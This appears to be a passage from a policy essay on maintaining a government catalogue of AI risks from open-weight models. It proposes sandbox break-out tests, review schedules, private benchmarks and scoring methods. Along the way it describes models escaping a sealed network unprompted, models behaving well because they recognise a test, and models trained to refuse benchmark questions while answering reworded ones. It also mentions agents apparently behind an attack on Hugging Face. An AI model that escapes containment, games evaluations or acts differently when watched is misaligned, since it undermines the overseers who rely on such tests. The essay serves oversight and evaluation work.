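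The next step is to measure that tendency. Testers could give the best open-weight models ordinary tasks in a sealed copy of a network with a deliberate weak point in its security, and count how often they exploit it to get out without being told to. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack once, but that run doesn't measure the tendency, because the testers had told it to attack. If no model got out, that would be only mildly reassuring. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might behave well because it recognises the test.

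The version record could look like this, using the deadlines suggested above:

| Version | Date | Trigger | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | July 2024 | NTIA's report | Entry opened as unproven, with one indicator and a yearly review |
| 1.1 | 23 July 2026 | Hugging Face discloses the attack on 16 July | Provisional note |
| 2.0 | 14 September 2026 | Full review | Entry split in two; break-out test commissioned; review every three months |
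| 2.1 | December 2026 | Calendar | First results for open-weight models |

The provisional note might have had to leave the attacker unnamed, since OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The full review would have had METR's findings, published on 26 August.

A single break-out by an unmodified open-weight model would activate the entry on exceeding limits. Responses could then include asking hosting companies to show that they can shut down a customer's agents within minutes. Restricting weights would need stronger evidence, namely that the closed models already in use do not pose the same danger.

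### How a catalogue decays

#### Entries that nobody tests

An official who inherits 60 entries will be tempted to change the date on each without reviewing it. After a few years the list looks current, although nobody has checked whether the indicators still work. The UK had planned for pandemics for years before Covid-19, but its plan was built around a different virus and was poorly suited to this one.

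It would help if the public list automatically marked an entry "not reviewed" when its owner misses a review or completes one without any new measurement. Each year the keeper should also pick a few entries at random and test them in an exercise. Officials would receive an invented reading and have to carry out the listed responses. They may discover that the agency listed as responsible has no legal power to act, or that the listed phone number belongs to someone who has left.

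#### Indicators that developers train towards

Once a test result can delay a release, developers have a reason to improve the result without reducing the danger. They could train a model to refuse the questions in a well-known biology test but still answer them when they are reworded. Rewarding high scores also distorts tests, as the gap between scores on public and private benchmarks shows.

The keeper should have a public and a private version of each important test and compare the results. If a new model looks 20 points safer than its predecessor on the public version but only three points safer on the private one, the public version probably no longer measures safety reliably. Private tests also leak over time, so the keeper should budget for replacing them.

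#### Political selection

Governments pay more attention to some risks than to others. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies' dependence on Chinese open-weight models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the report's account of the specific risks "a bit handwavy". The committees warned that ordinary security checks might miss problems in Chinese models, and Uren replies that this is presumably true of any AI system.

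The subject still belongs in a catalogue, because in August 2026, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. But the entry should describe the mechanism, such as a hidden flaw in a widely used base model, and apply the same test to models from every country. DoorDash, one of the companies the committees questioned, already takes precautions that work just as well on American models: it treats its models' outputs as untrusted, checks the files cryptographically and accepts only secure formats.

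Pressure can also keep a risk off the list or soften a finding. ABC News, citing two anonymous former officials, reports that CAISI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre might alter or play down findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, but more money would not make the centre a good keeper of the catalogue if it could not publish bad news.

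One safeguard is to let anyone nominate a risk and to require the catalogue's keeper to publish its reasons for any refusal within a fixed time. Another is to separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on restrictions. Comparing lists from different jurisdictions would also help, since a risk that appears on the British and EU lists but not on the American one at least needs an explanation.

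#### Secrecy

Some details in the catalogue shouldn't be public. An entry that explained exactly which laboratory step a model had made easier would help the people it was meant to stop. But secrecy also protects officials from criticism, and an agency can easily classify far more than it needs to.

The UK pairs a classified assessment with a public register, which is a reasonable model. The public version could list each entry's general scenario, owner, status and last review date, while test questions and technical findings stay in a restricted version that some outside experts have clearance to read. Details that are dangerous only temporarily, such as those of an unfixed software flaw, can be published once the danger has passed.

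Officials can use cryptography to show, with little effort, that they have not moved a secret threshold. The owner writes down the threshold with a long string of random characters, uses a hash function to turn this text into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can work out the threshold from the fingerprint. When the owner later releases the text, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the text is unchanged.

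### Measuring a catalogue's quality

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of real incidents that the catalogue had already listed. If outsiders collected 40 incidents involving open-weight models in a year and 30 matched existing entries, the score would be 75%. That score could hide a serious gap if the matches covered 28 of 30 frauds but only two of ten social harms, which the catalogue is also meant to cover.

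A keeper could also reach 100% with one entry that read "criminals misuse AI". An incident should count as listed only if the entry had described who would cause the harm and how, and had named something to measure. The Hugging Face break-in would therefore not count as listed in NTIA's 2024 report, because the report's endnote named nothing to measure.

Warning time runs from the day an indicator crosses its threshold to the first known harm. Suppose five harms occur, and indicators crossed their thresholds nine, six and four months before three of them but not before the other two. The keeper should count the two failures as zero, which gives a median of four months. Leaving them out would raise the median to six months and overstate how much warning the catalogue gave. The keeper should also compare each warning time with the time needed to respond. If every response took nine months,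 only one of the five would have been ready.

False alarms are harder to count. If officials act on a warning and no harm follows, either the warning was wrong or the response worked. The owner can often find out which by testing whether the model had the ability that caused the alarm.

Officials should accept some false alarms. If a harm is 20 times as large as the burden of preventing it, responding is worthwhile as long as more than one alarm in 20 is real. Officials should tolerate even more false alarms for a step that takes little effort, such as asking hospitals to list their old computers, and far fewer for an order to withhold weights.

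Forecasts need a score as well. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 10% to each of ten events, one of which occurs, scores (0.9² + 9 × 0.1²)/10, or 0.09. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The score is almost useless for rare harms. If ten years passed without an AI-assisted epidemic, a forecaster who had put the chance at 0.3% a year and one who had called it impossible would both have nearly perfect scores, with the second slightly ahead. The keeper should therefore also ask forecasters questions that will be settled within about a year, such as whether an open-weight model will complete AISI's 32-step attack in at least half of its attempts by next summer. The catalogue can then show their record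 on those questions beside their estimates for the epidemic.
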